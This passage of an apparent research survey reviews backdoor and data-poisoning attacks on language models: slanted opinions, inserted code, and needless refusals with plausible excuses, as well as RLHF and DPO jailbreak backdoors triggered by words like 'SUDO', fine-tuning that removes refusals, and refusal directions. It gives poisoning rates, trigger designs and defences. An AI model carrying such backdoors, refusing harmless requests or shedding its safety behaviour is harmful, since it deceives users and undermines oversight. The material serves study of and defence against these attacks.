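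The poisoned examples trained the model to repeat the phrase, but it rarely did. It often produced a single character and stopped. Its answers averaged 2 characters, against 27 for the unpoisoned model. The poisoning therefore made the model fail on new tasks, but not in the way the attacker had chosen.

Whether the failure spread depended on how many tasks were poisoned. Wan and colleagues always used 756 poisoned examples but divided them among different numbers of tasks. With two tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, barely more than the unpoisoned model's. With 18 tasks, it varied widely between runs, from 8.0 to 43.5 points. With 36 tasks, it was between 42.9 and 46.0. An attacker who controls only one dataset, even a large one, would probably not cause such a general failure.

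### Slanted answers and inserted code

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, studied an attack that leaves the answers fluent and relevant. The backdoored model responds as if somebody had added an extra instruction to the user's request, although nobody has. If x is the request, p the attacker's hidden instruction and T the set of requests that trigger the backdoor, the model M should behave like this:

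M(x) = the response to x and p together, if x belongs to T
M(x) = the response to x alone, otherwise

The trigger T is a topic, such as Joe Biden, so requests that discuss it activate the backdoor without a fixed phrase. Yan and colleagues concede that "targeted poisoning attack" is the stricter name, because the trigger is part of the request's meaning. It is still a backdoor because the behaviour appears only under a condition that the attacker chose.

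Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama model trained on 52,002 examples to follow instructions. They replaced 520 of the examples, or 1%, with ones that slanted the answers on one topic. They gave the poisoned model 200 new requests on that topic and had ChatGPT rate the tone of the answers. For comparison, they explicitly told an unpoisoned Alpaca to be negative.

| Topic | Negative answers, unpoisoned | Unpoisoned, openly told to be negative | Poisoned |
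|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The hidden instruction worked better than the open one in all three cases. For Biden, 26 poisoned examples made 26% of answers negative, and 52 raised that to 40%. Using more than 520 did not increase the share further, probably because some requests leave no room for criticism, such as a question about whose vice president he was. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was the hardest topic because the pretraining data already contained so much discussion of it.

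The bias hardly spread to related topics. After the attack targeting Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. GPT-4's quality rating for the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. The researchers themselves found the bias hard to recognise without looking things up.

The researchers also tried the attack on GPT-3.5, a commercial model, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned version gave negative answers to 29% of the requests about Biden, compared with 0.5% for a clean version.

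Inserting code was harder than shifting opinions. Yan and colleagues tried to make Alpaca add a harmless line, which prints a short message, to every Python program. With 520 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers to 164 programming problems and in 3.0% of answers to Java questions. The attack only began to work at a poisoning rate of about 0.5%, ten times the rate that had shifted opinions on Biden. The line stood in for malicious code, but it was always the same. A security hole that has to fit the surrounding program might be even harder to teach.

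### Advertising and needless refusals

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, tested two attacks that a dishonest competitor might use. One was meant to make a model advertise McDonald's by mentioning it in answers, and the other to make the model less useful by having it refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse. They poisoned 520 to 5,200 of 52,000 instruction examples (1% to 10%) and trained three sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta.

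Both attacks worked on test instructions from a different source. One poisoned model responded that it could not name the largest US state because it had no access to real-time information. Shu and colleagues counted a refusal as a success only if it came with a reason, since a bare apology would look suspicious.

Neither attack had a trigger, so the model might advertise or refuse in response to any request. This was data poisoning without a backdoor. A trigger would make needless refusals harder to notice, because the model could refuse only questions about, say, one company's products. Yan and colleagues' scheme allows this if p is an instruction to refuse, but neither group tested it.

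Needless refusals are also easier to find in the training data than advertisements. GPT-4 gave the clean examples an average rating of 8.07 out of 10, the examples with the brand name 7.95, and the refusals 4.36.

Shu and colleagues report that the poisoning did not damage general knowledge. Their mid-sized model scored 25.4% on a standard test both before and after the attacks. But the test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Because the model started near that level, the result cannot rule out damage in a more capable one.

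### Prompts the attacker cannot foresee

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who supplies the whole model. The user puts a few solved examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. People describe the same task in different words, so a backdoor that works with only one wording is of little use to an attacker. With every reasonable prompt, the backdoor must activate reliably and the model must behave normally on clean inputs. The model should also remain as good as before at all other tasks, a condition that did not arise for single-purpose classifiers.

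They planted backdoors in models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters, training with a single wording of the task. In the largest model, the sentiment classification backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of 12 wordings not used in training. Wordings that gave high accuracy on clean inputs also tended to give high attack success rates, so a user who searches for the best prompt is likely to find one that makes the backdoor more reliable.

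Preserving performance on other tasks was harder. In the same model, the German-to-English translation score fell from 28.5 to 11.8. Other models lost less, but anyone using this one for translation would have noticed the drop.

A rare trigger word is unlikely to activate a backdoor by accident, but it looks odd in a prompt. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a trigger split into two common words, one in the instruction and one in the text it applies to. The backdoor is meant to activate only when both words appear in their assigned places. In the paper's threat model, the attacker also controls the whole training process.

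The attack was tested on a classifier for emotions in short messages, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack success rate was 100%, and incomplete or misplaced triggers set off the backdoor at most 2.06% of the time. An unpoisoned model gave the target label to 16.5% of the inputs containing the trigger, so the poisoning accounts for about 84 of the 100 percentage points.

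The 3% covers only the examples with the complete trigger. Huang and colleagues also added five sets of the same size, in which part of the trigger was missing or in the wrong place and the answer was normal. In total, they altered or added examples equal to 18% of the original training set. A supplier can change that much data, but a contributor probably could not.

### Defences and what they cost

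Wan and colleagues noticed that the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the ordinary ones, as Wallace and colleagues had seen in 2020. A developer can use this as a defense by stopping training early, training with a lower learning rate, or deleting the examples on which a partly trained model still has a high loss. Wan and colleagues tried all three against the attack with 100 wrong-label examples.

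| Defence | Triggered texts misclassified | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Delete the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two rounds of training instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Use a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

The deletion removed half of the poisoned examples, but its success depends heavily on when the losses are measured. Wan and colleagues measured them after two rounds of training. After six rounds, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and a developer would have had to delete 53.2% of the data to remove half of them.

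Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and discarded the low-rated ones. This drastic filter kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples, although they cite work in which small sets of good examples were enough for instruction tuning. Against a negative slant on Biden, it left about 14 of the 520 poisoned examples, and the model's slant fell to the level of a clean model. It did much worse against a positive slant on Biden, apparently because ChatGPT rated flattering answers highly. About 106 poisoned examples survived, and because the filter removed an even larger share of the clean examples, the poisoning rate rose slightly, from 1% to 1.14%.

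Asking the poisoned Alpaca to be accurate and unbiased barely changed the opinions in its answers. The same request helped more with GPT-3.5, but 12% of the answers about Biden were still negative.

Kandpal and colleagues found that about 500 steps of further training on ordinary text, compared with 400,000 for pretraining, largely removed their backdoor, however long the attacker had trained it in. In one model, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 37% after training on Wikipedia articles, 13% after training on web pages, and 6% after training on books, the same rate as in the unpoisoned original. Unlike Kurita and colleagues' backdoor, this one was not designed to withstand fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence that retraining would stop a more careful attacker. Users who can access a model only through a paid service cannot retrain it this way.

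### Conflicting results on model size

Wan and colleagues reported that larger models are easier to poison. With 100 wrong-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate was more than double that of the 770-million-parameter model. In the correct-label setting, the smaller model's rate was 24.8%, compared with 55.6% in the main experiment. Larger models also needed fewer rounds of training to learn the backdoor. Wan and colleagues think a strength of larger models makes them more vulnerable, since they learn more from each example and apply it more readily to new tasks.

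The other comparisons of that year, including their own second experiment, do not all agree.

| Study and target behaviour | Model sizes (parameters) | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, wrong positive label | 770 million to 11 billion | Stronger up to 3 billion, then level |
| Wan and colleagues, useless output | 770 million to 11 billion | Weaker at 11 billion: 25.0 points lost instead of 36.9 |
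| Yan and colleagues, negative answers on Biden | 7 to 65 billion | Stronger: 40.5% instead of 33.0% |
| Yan and colleagues, inserted code | 7 and 13 billion | Weaker |
| Shu and colleagues, brand name | 350 million to 6.7 billion | Stronger |
| Shu and colleagues, needless refusal | 350 million to 6.7 billion | Middle size learned fastest |
| Kandpal and colleagues, changed wording | 1.3 to 6 billion | More reliable |
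| Huang and colleagues, split trigger | 7 to 30 billion | Needed more poisoned data |

The top row levels off because the 3-billion-parameter model already misclassified almost everything, so the larger one could not do much worse. Yan and colleagues got the increase in the third row by fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters, which uses fewer computing resources. When they trained all the parameters of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, size made little difference to the slant.

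The evidence in the last row is weak. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but the success rate for attacks on their largest model was 50.8% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 96.5% at 3%, 50.3% at 5% and 100% at 10%. At 1%, both larger models were easier to attack than the smallest, for which the success rate was 28.1%.

Across several of the rows, larger models seem to learn a meaningful rule, such as a low opinion of a person, faster than smaller models do, but learn junk, such as a pointless line of code, more slowly. Yan and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models may be less affected by noise in the training data. The pattern is only a guess, because the studies covered few model sizes and used very different set-ups. From 2024, researchers tested the question on many more models.

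### Refusals left alone

These attacks all spoiled or slanted output that the model would have given anyway. Wan and colleagues got a model to label threats as harmless but did not try to get it to write one. Shu and colleagues made a model refuse requests it should have answered. None of the five studies tested whether a trigger could make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

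Most of the models would have been poorly suited to such a test, because they were pretrained models with some instruction tuning and little or no safety training to undo. Wan and colleagues explicitly limited their study to instruction tuning, leaving out the training on human feedback that may follow it. The first jailbreak backdoor, at the end of 2023, was planted through that feedback.

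## Late 2023: a trigger word planted through human feedback

In 2022, Anthropic published a large set of human preferences that researchers still use for training. Annotators wrote messages to a language model, read two answers to each and chose one. For part of the set, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic treated the other as preferred. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, asked what a dishonest annotator could achieve in a similar job.

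Their attacker wants a single word that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request. They compare this word to sudo, a command that on many computers gives a user administrator rights, and use "SUDO" as the trigger in most of their experiments. Unlike the earlier attacks, this one had to reverse what safety training teaches and work on requests the attacker had never seen.

### What the annotator controls

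In Rando and Tramèr's setup, an honest annotator marks the less harmful of two answers as better. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain the trigger and marks the more harmful answer instead. The attacker cannot write the answers or control how the training runs. The harmful requests would not look suspicious, because the developer collects such requests on purpose.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack instead of hiring annotators. They took the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, about 42,500 comparisons, added the trigger to a random share of the requests, and swapped their labels. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, including the poisoned ones, but they report that the attack also works if the data for this stage is clean.

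The backdoor then has to survive two more training stages. First, the reward model has to learn from the poisoned comparisons to score harmful answers higher when the trigger is present. Reinforcement learning then has to transfer that preference to the chat model.

### One reversed label

For each comparison, the reward model gives both answers a score, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) ]

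r_chosen is the score of the answer that the annotator preferred, and r_rejected is the score of the other answer. The fraction in the brackets is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice.

Suppose the reward model gives the safe answer a score of 2 and the harmful answer a score of 0. If an honest annotator chose the safe answer, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If a dishonest annotator chose the harmful answer, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator rejected, so the reversed label changes them about seven times as much as the honest one (0.88 against 0.12), raising the harmful answer's score and lowering the safe answer's.

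If the reversed labels had nothing else in common, the honest ones would outweigh them. With 19 honest labels for every reversed one on similar comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the safe answer scores 2.9 points above the harmful one. But the poisoned requests all contain the trigger, so the reward model can keep scoring the safe answer 2 and the harmful one 0 on ordinary requests, and learn to swap those scores when the trigger is present. The loss is then 0.13 in both cases.

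### The reward model was easy to poison

Rando and Tramèr tested the reward models on about 2,200 comparisons, with and without the trigger. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the answer labeled less harmful in the original data.

| Poisoning rate | 7 billion, clean | 7 billion, triggered | 13 billion, clean | 13 billion, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
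| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The 73% accuracy on clean inputs matches the best results on this data, according to Rando and Tramèr. Higher accuracy is hard to reach because people often disagree about which of two answers is more harmful. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to make both reward models prefer the more harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger was present. Clean accuracy hardly changed at any poisoning rate.

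The last rows of the table are close to the worst possible result. A reward model that reversed all its judgements would be right about 26% of the time, because its former mistakes would become correct answers. This explains why poisoning more than 5% of the data made little further difference to accuracy.

The choice of poisoned examples mattered little at this stage. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning only the conversations with the most harmful answers, and then only conversations about murder. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, both attacks did somewhat worse than random selection, but from 3% up they did about as well or better. Six other triggers, one of them a single character, gave similar results.

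### The chat model was harder to poison

In the next stage, the chat model writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning changes its weights to raise this quantity on average:

r(p, x) − β · D

The first term is the reward model's score for answer x to request p. D measures how far the chat model has moved from the fine-tuned model it started as, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, a model can drift into strange text that scores well. Rando and Tramèr also added a term that preserves the model's ability to continue ordinary text. They used the same requests as for the reward model, including those with the trigger.

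They then gave each chat model 224 test requests with and without the trigger. A separate reward model, trained on clean data, scored how harmless the answers were. They removed the trigger from the request before scoring, so only the answer could affect the score. Adding the trigger to requests made no difference for an unpoisoned chat model, so the word does not work as a jailbreak without the poisoning.

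The trigger had little effect when up to 4% of the data was poisoned. At 5%, it made the answers of both chat models much more harmful, and at 10% the effect was stronger. For a later public contest in finding such triggers, described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) poisoned 25% of the data to ensure strong backdoors.

Five percent is about 2,100 comparisons, ten times as many as were needed to corrupt the reward model. Rando and Tramèr think an attacker might not manage to poison that many in practice. But in a workforce as small as OpenAI's forty contractors, two people could reach this rate by poisoning every comparison they made.

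The study reports average harmlessness scores instead of the share of requests that the model answered, so it gives no attack success rate for the finished chat models. The scores without the trigger stayed level as the poisoning rate rose, but a harmlessness score can miss other damage. In the samples that Rando and Tramèr published, both models poisoned at 10% responded to several trigger-free harmful requests with only an ellipsis. An ellipsis is harmless, but a developer who read the answers would have noticed it. The unpoisoned models sometimes responded "Sorry, what?", so part of the problem was the training itself, which Rando and Tramèr call brittle.

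### Why small doses failed

Rando and Tramèr had not expected the chat model to resist poisoning so well. They suggest that because annotators often disagree, training on human feedback has to tolerate many inconsistent labels, and that this also protects it against a few deliberately wrong ones.

The paper's results fit this explanation badly. Inconsistent labels affect the reward model, but the reward model was already compromised at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. At 4%, the smaller reward model judged only 30.4% of triggered comparisons correctly, close to a complete reversal, yet the chat model still behaved safely. The resistance must therefore come mainly from reinforcement learning.

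In that stage, the attacker does not control the answers. The reward model can reward a harmful answer to a triggered request only if the chat model produces one, and a chat model trained mostly on harmless answers rarely does. More poisoned requests give it more chances. Rando and Tramèr also mention this effect, but they do not separate it from the reward model's growing confidence.

The researchers also ran two passes of reinforcement learning over the data at a poisoning rate of 3%. The backdoor then worked, but less well than after one pass at 5%. They conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered requests the model sees, which was about 2,550 over the two passes at 3% and 2,130 in the single pass at 5%. But the reward model was also less thoroughly poisoned at 3%, and this may explain the weaker backdoor. Its accuracy on triggered comparisons was 38.2%,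 compared with 28.2% at 5%.

Another attack on the same kind of training had the opposite result. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group whenever it could, without any trigger. They added poisoned comparisons equal to 1 to 5% of the original data. In most of their experiments, one round of reinforcement learning at least doubled the share of answers the attacker wanted, and more rounds usually raised it further.

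Three differences probably helped this attack. The attacker supplied the preferred answers instead of choosing between two that a model had written. The training method sampled 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, so even a rare answer had a good chance of turning up. It is also easier to teach a chat model to praise a company than to comply with requests it has learned to refuse.

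### Conditions that helped or hindered the attacker

The design of the experiment suggests that 5% is too high an estimate for a skilled attacker. The answers in Anthropic's data came from Anthropic's own models, so Rando and Tramèr could not choose requests that would draw harmful answers from LLaMA-2. A real annotator would work with the model under attack and could look for its weak points.

Reusing the requests had the opposite effect, because the same triggered requests appeared in both stages and gave the chat model thousands of chances to be rewarded for a harmful answer. If a developer used fresh requests for reinforcement learning, the chat model might never see the trigger, and so would not learn to treat it differently from any other word. Rando and Tramèr did not test this. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened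 their attack, although that attack had no trigger.

The experiment also assumed that nobody checks the labels. In Anthropic's procedure, the same person wrote the request and judged the answers. If a second person had judged the answers, a dishonest request writer could have added the trigger but could not have reversed the label. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, object that annotators usually only rank answers and cannot change the request. They add that a developer could easily spot a word like "SUDO" in the data.

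Their own attack only reverses labels, and its trigger is a question that begins with "How". It is meant to make answers longer, which costs more for users who pay by length. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the poisoned model gave longer answers than an unpoisoned one to 70% of the questions with the trigger and 54% of those without it. An annotator who only ranks answers can therefore plant a backdoor, but the effect is much weaker and does not involve refusals.

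Some developers also train models on the ratings that users give in a chat window. Rando and Tramèr expect these to be harder to check than ratings from hired annotators. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested an attack by ordinary users. When 10% of 2,000 comparisons were poisoned, the planted content appeared in 5% of the model's open-ended answers, a small effect for such a high poisoning rate.

A later attack worked with far fewer examples. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a jailbreak backdoor with about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the data. They attacked a form of reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks of the answers instead of a reward model.

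### How far the backdoor spread

Once the poisoning rate was high enough, the trigger worked on requests and topics absent from the poisoned data. To find out why, Rando and Tramèr trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone. Even at a 10% poisoning rate, the model did not learn a backdoor that worked on new requests. They conclude that reinforcement learning caused the generalisation.

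Such a difference plausibly arises because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy particular answers, whereas reinforcement learning favours any answer that scores well. Each poisoned answer here was the worse of two, so it may have been only slightly harmful. A reversed reward model gives its highest scores to the most harmful answers, including ones that nobody wrote for the training set.

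But the comparison covers only one supervised fine-tuning setup. The models also trained at this stage on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, which is about as large as the harmlessness part and was not poisoned. If the comparison used the same mixture, the actual poisoning rates were about half the stated 5% and 10%. Later supervised attacks using other data produced backdoors that worked on many kinds of harmful request, so supervised fine-tuning does not always fail this way.

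The murder experiment raises a doubt about the other half of the conclusion. When 3% of the data was poisoned, using only examples about murder, the chat model gave harmful answers to triggered requests about murder but changed little on other harmful topics. This attack needed a smaller share of poisoned data than the general one, probably because the model had a narrower behaviour to learn.

The reward model in the same experiment generalised much further. Although its poisoned training examples were all about murder, it learned to usually prefer the wrong answer whenever the trigger was present, and its accuracy on triggered comparisons across all topics was 30.2%. The chat model learned the harmful behaviour only for murder. During reinforcement learning, the trigger appeared only in requests about murder, so the chat model had no occasion to try harmful answers to other triggered requests.

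This suggests that the general backdoor needed varied poisoned requests as well as reinforcement learning. The main experiment was a fairly easy test of generalisation, because its test requests came from the same collection as the training requests and resembled them in style and subject. Wan and colleagues had found something similar in instruction tuning, where a general failure appeared only after they spread the poisoned examples over many tasks.

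Rando and Tramèr also conclude that model size makes no difference, since the backdoor worked in both chat models at a 5% poisoning rate. But they tested only two chat model sizes, one not quite double the other, which is too few to settle this, and both models learned from a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

### Preference training without a reward model

In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the loss has the same form as for a reward model, but the score of an answer y to a prompt x comes from the chat model's own probabilities:

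r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the probability the model now gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. A reversed label therefore directly makes the harmful answer more probable. Since the attack no longer has to pass from one model to another, it might need less poisoned data.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this with the same Anthropic data and the same kind of poisoned comparisons. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. They report that DPO needs only 0.5% poisoned data when the examples are carefully selected, compared with at least 4% for reinforcement learning with random examples. With random examples, Llama 2 still needed about 4% under DPO. After five passes over the data, its triggered answers averaged 2.26 at a poisoning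 rate of 0.5% and 3.43 at 4%.

The attack was more effective when the examples were selected. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean copy of the model and used it to find the comparisons likely to have the most influence. With these, a rate of 0.5% gave a rating of 3.42 after five passes, though only 2.09 after two. An annotator could rarely select examples this way, because it requires access to the model and the most influential examples for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for two other models.

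Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained mainly with DPO. In one test, they poisoned 3% of Anthropic's data to make the models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. In the second, they reversed labels in 5% of another preference dataset to make answers less helpful, truthful or honest, or less faithful to the user's instructions. The trigger in both tests was a short, ordinary question at the end of the prompt. They measured success in the first test as the poisoned model's rate of mentioning the chosen name or topic after the trigger, minus an unpoisoned model's rate.

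Averaged over the four names, the increase was 0.7 percentage points for one model with 9 billion parameters and 81.9 points for another with 14 billion. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model mentioned Tesla 5.6 points more often and Trump 86.1 points more often. When Fu and colleagues used "SUDO" as the trigger instead of the ordinary question, the figure for Tesla rose to 96.6 points. A low score in this benchmark may therefore mean only that the trigger was hard to learn.

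In the second test, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty by no more than 12. Only a smaller experiment with one Llama 2 model measured harmlessness. The harmlessness score of triggered answers fell by 22.7 points with DPO and by 15.9 to 22.2 points with four related methods. The smallest drop was with IPO, a variant designed to fit the training labels less closely. Triggered answers therefore became less safe, but the scores do not measure how many harmful requests the model complied with, so they are weaker evidence of a jailbreak backdoor than the reinforcement learning results.

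Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate. For Llama 3 and Tesla, they describe the result with the equation

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. They infer that even a little poisoned data can change a model dramatically. The equation gives a different impression. Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the share by about four, but the share starts at 0.06%, so 1% poisoned data raises it only to about 0.25%, or one answer in 400. This is consistent with the resistance to small doses that Rando and Tramèr observed, at least for an ordinary question as the trigger.

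A quality filter prevented most of the damage in the second test. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of comparisons that a scoring method rated highest. This reduced the trigger's effect on the helpfulness of Llama 3 from 48.0 to 8.4 points, but it discarded 90% of the training data. Using a second model to screen the answers for unsafe content made almost no difference, probably because the answers were unhelpful rather than unsafe.

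Another experiment used the current year as the trigger. The poisoned examples used the years 2024 and 2025, and the clean ones used 2022 and 2023. The backdoor also worked with 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data. Llama 3 had apparently learned a rule about later years rather than two separate triggers.

Fu and colleagues also moved the poisoned examples from preference training to supervised fine-tuning. This raised the average increase in mentions from 3.6 to 86.4 points in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and from 42.5 to 95.3 in Llama 3. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to write the attacker's text, while preference training only makes that text more probable than an alternative, and the model may still be more likely to write something else. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found the same gap under DPO with 10% poisoned comparisons, where what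 the models had learned about preferred answers carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

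## 2023 to 2026: how a trigger can switch off refusals

The chat models in Rando and Tramèr's experiment stayed safe until about 2,100 comparisons were poisoned. A month before that study appeared, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, had removed most of a commercial model's refusals with ten examples. (This is Xiangyu Qi, not the Qi of *Hidden Killer*.)

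Qi and colleagues took two models with extensive safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other requests from 11 categories that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that got a 5, the score for fully doing what the request asks.

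| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Ten examples can't contain the answers to 330 requests on different subjects, so the models must have had most of that knowledge already. The fine-tuning changed whether they used it. Training on the 100 examples did little other damage, lowering GPT-3.5's score on a general test of chat quality from 8.00 to 7.46 out of 10. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

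Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Ten harmless examples that trained GPT-3.5 to act as a fully obedient assistant raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Ordinary instruction data also weakened refusals, but much less. After one pass over Alpaca, a standard set of harmless instructions, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Any fine-tuning may therefore make a model less safe, so a study of a jailbreak backdoor has to separate this general loss from the effect of the trigger.

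The general loss of refusals would also expose an attack in the first safety test. Qi and colleagues showed how to get around such tests by adding a trigger of three meaningless words to the 100 harmful requests and mixing in 100 harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. The resulting GPT-3.5 model gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of the test requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it. The refusals had confined most of the damage to triggered requests, although the attack was about 28 percentage points weaker than without them. The main comparison does not include the original model's response to the trigger, but three meaningless words are unlikely to jailbreak it.

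This was a short demonstration on one model, in a paper mostly about other risks, but it showed a jailbreak backdoor before Rando and Tramèr published the first detailed study of one. The demonstration used only supervised fine-tuning, which in Rando and Tramèr's experiment did not produce a backdoor that worked on new requests.

### The first few words

Because a model writes its answer token by token, the chance of a harmful answer is roughly a product of two factors:

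P(harmful answer) ≈ P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

If a safety-trained model starts to comply with 2% of harmful requests and continues in 80% of those cases, it gives a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning makes it start to comply with 95% of them, and it still continues in 80% of those cases, it gives a harmful answer to 76%.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), a study of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma models, argues that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Once a model has begun to answer, it probably continues because the articles in its pretraining data seldom start an explanation and then break off to apologise. The paper also proposes a fine-tuning method that protects the first tokens from change.

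Safety training can be deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training reduced the probability of unsafe tokens at each position in an answer. From the 20th to the 100th token, the average reduction was 3.3 on the paper's scale with direct preference optimisation and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages. The staged method also better resisted attacks that supply the opening words of the answer.

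A model that has started a harmful answer still represents the answer as harmful internally, but this no longer leads to a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of answers and examined the model's internal state at those points. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart there, and the difference was clearer in longer answers.

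### A direction for refusal

Other researchers looked for the refusal inside the network. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called its activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a particular combination of those numbers.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found the direction by averaging the activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

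r = average activations (harmful) − average activations (harmless)

To remove the direction from a list of activations h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and r̂ · h is the projection, a number that measures how far h extends in that direction. The chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers instead added r to the activations, the models refused harmless requests.

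Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes a study by Wollschläger and colleagues in which whole families of directions could control refusal. It also describes one in which Zhao and colleagues (a different team from the backdoor survey's) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including some made on safety grounds and some made because the model lacked an ability, and found that they had different directions. However, pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and needlessly refusing harmless ones.

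These results suggest how a jailbreak backdoor could work with very little poisoned data. The trigger would only need to weaken the refusal signal or make the model begin its response by complying, and the model would then give a harmful answer it was already able to produce.

### A backdoor built from one harmless word

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, tested this idea by leaving harmful answers out of the training data. They added a trigger word to harmful requests that the model normally refused, and gave each one the one-word answer "Sure". They paired an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger with refusals. Harmless instructions made up the rest of the 1,000 to 10,000 examples. A filter that checked only the answers would have flagged nothing, although the data did contain harmful requests.

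The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 chat models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and tested each on 100 new harmful requests that the original model had refused. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were unsafe. The results are medians of three runs. As the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50, the share of answers beginning with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% for prompts with the trigger. Beyond about 50 examples, the attack success rate levelled off at 60 to 80%. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers less than 15% of the time. This rate is low but shows some general loss of safety, since the original model had refused all of these requests.

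The threshold of about 50 poisoned examples hardly changed when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, although the poisoning rate fell from 5% to 0.5%. It was also similar for both model sizes. Souly and colleagues had reported a similar dependence on the number of poisoned examples in their fine-tuning experiments. Results from two sizes of one model family are weak evidence about much larger models.

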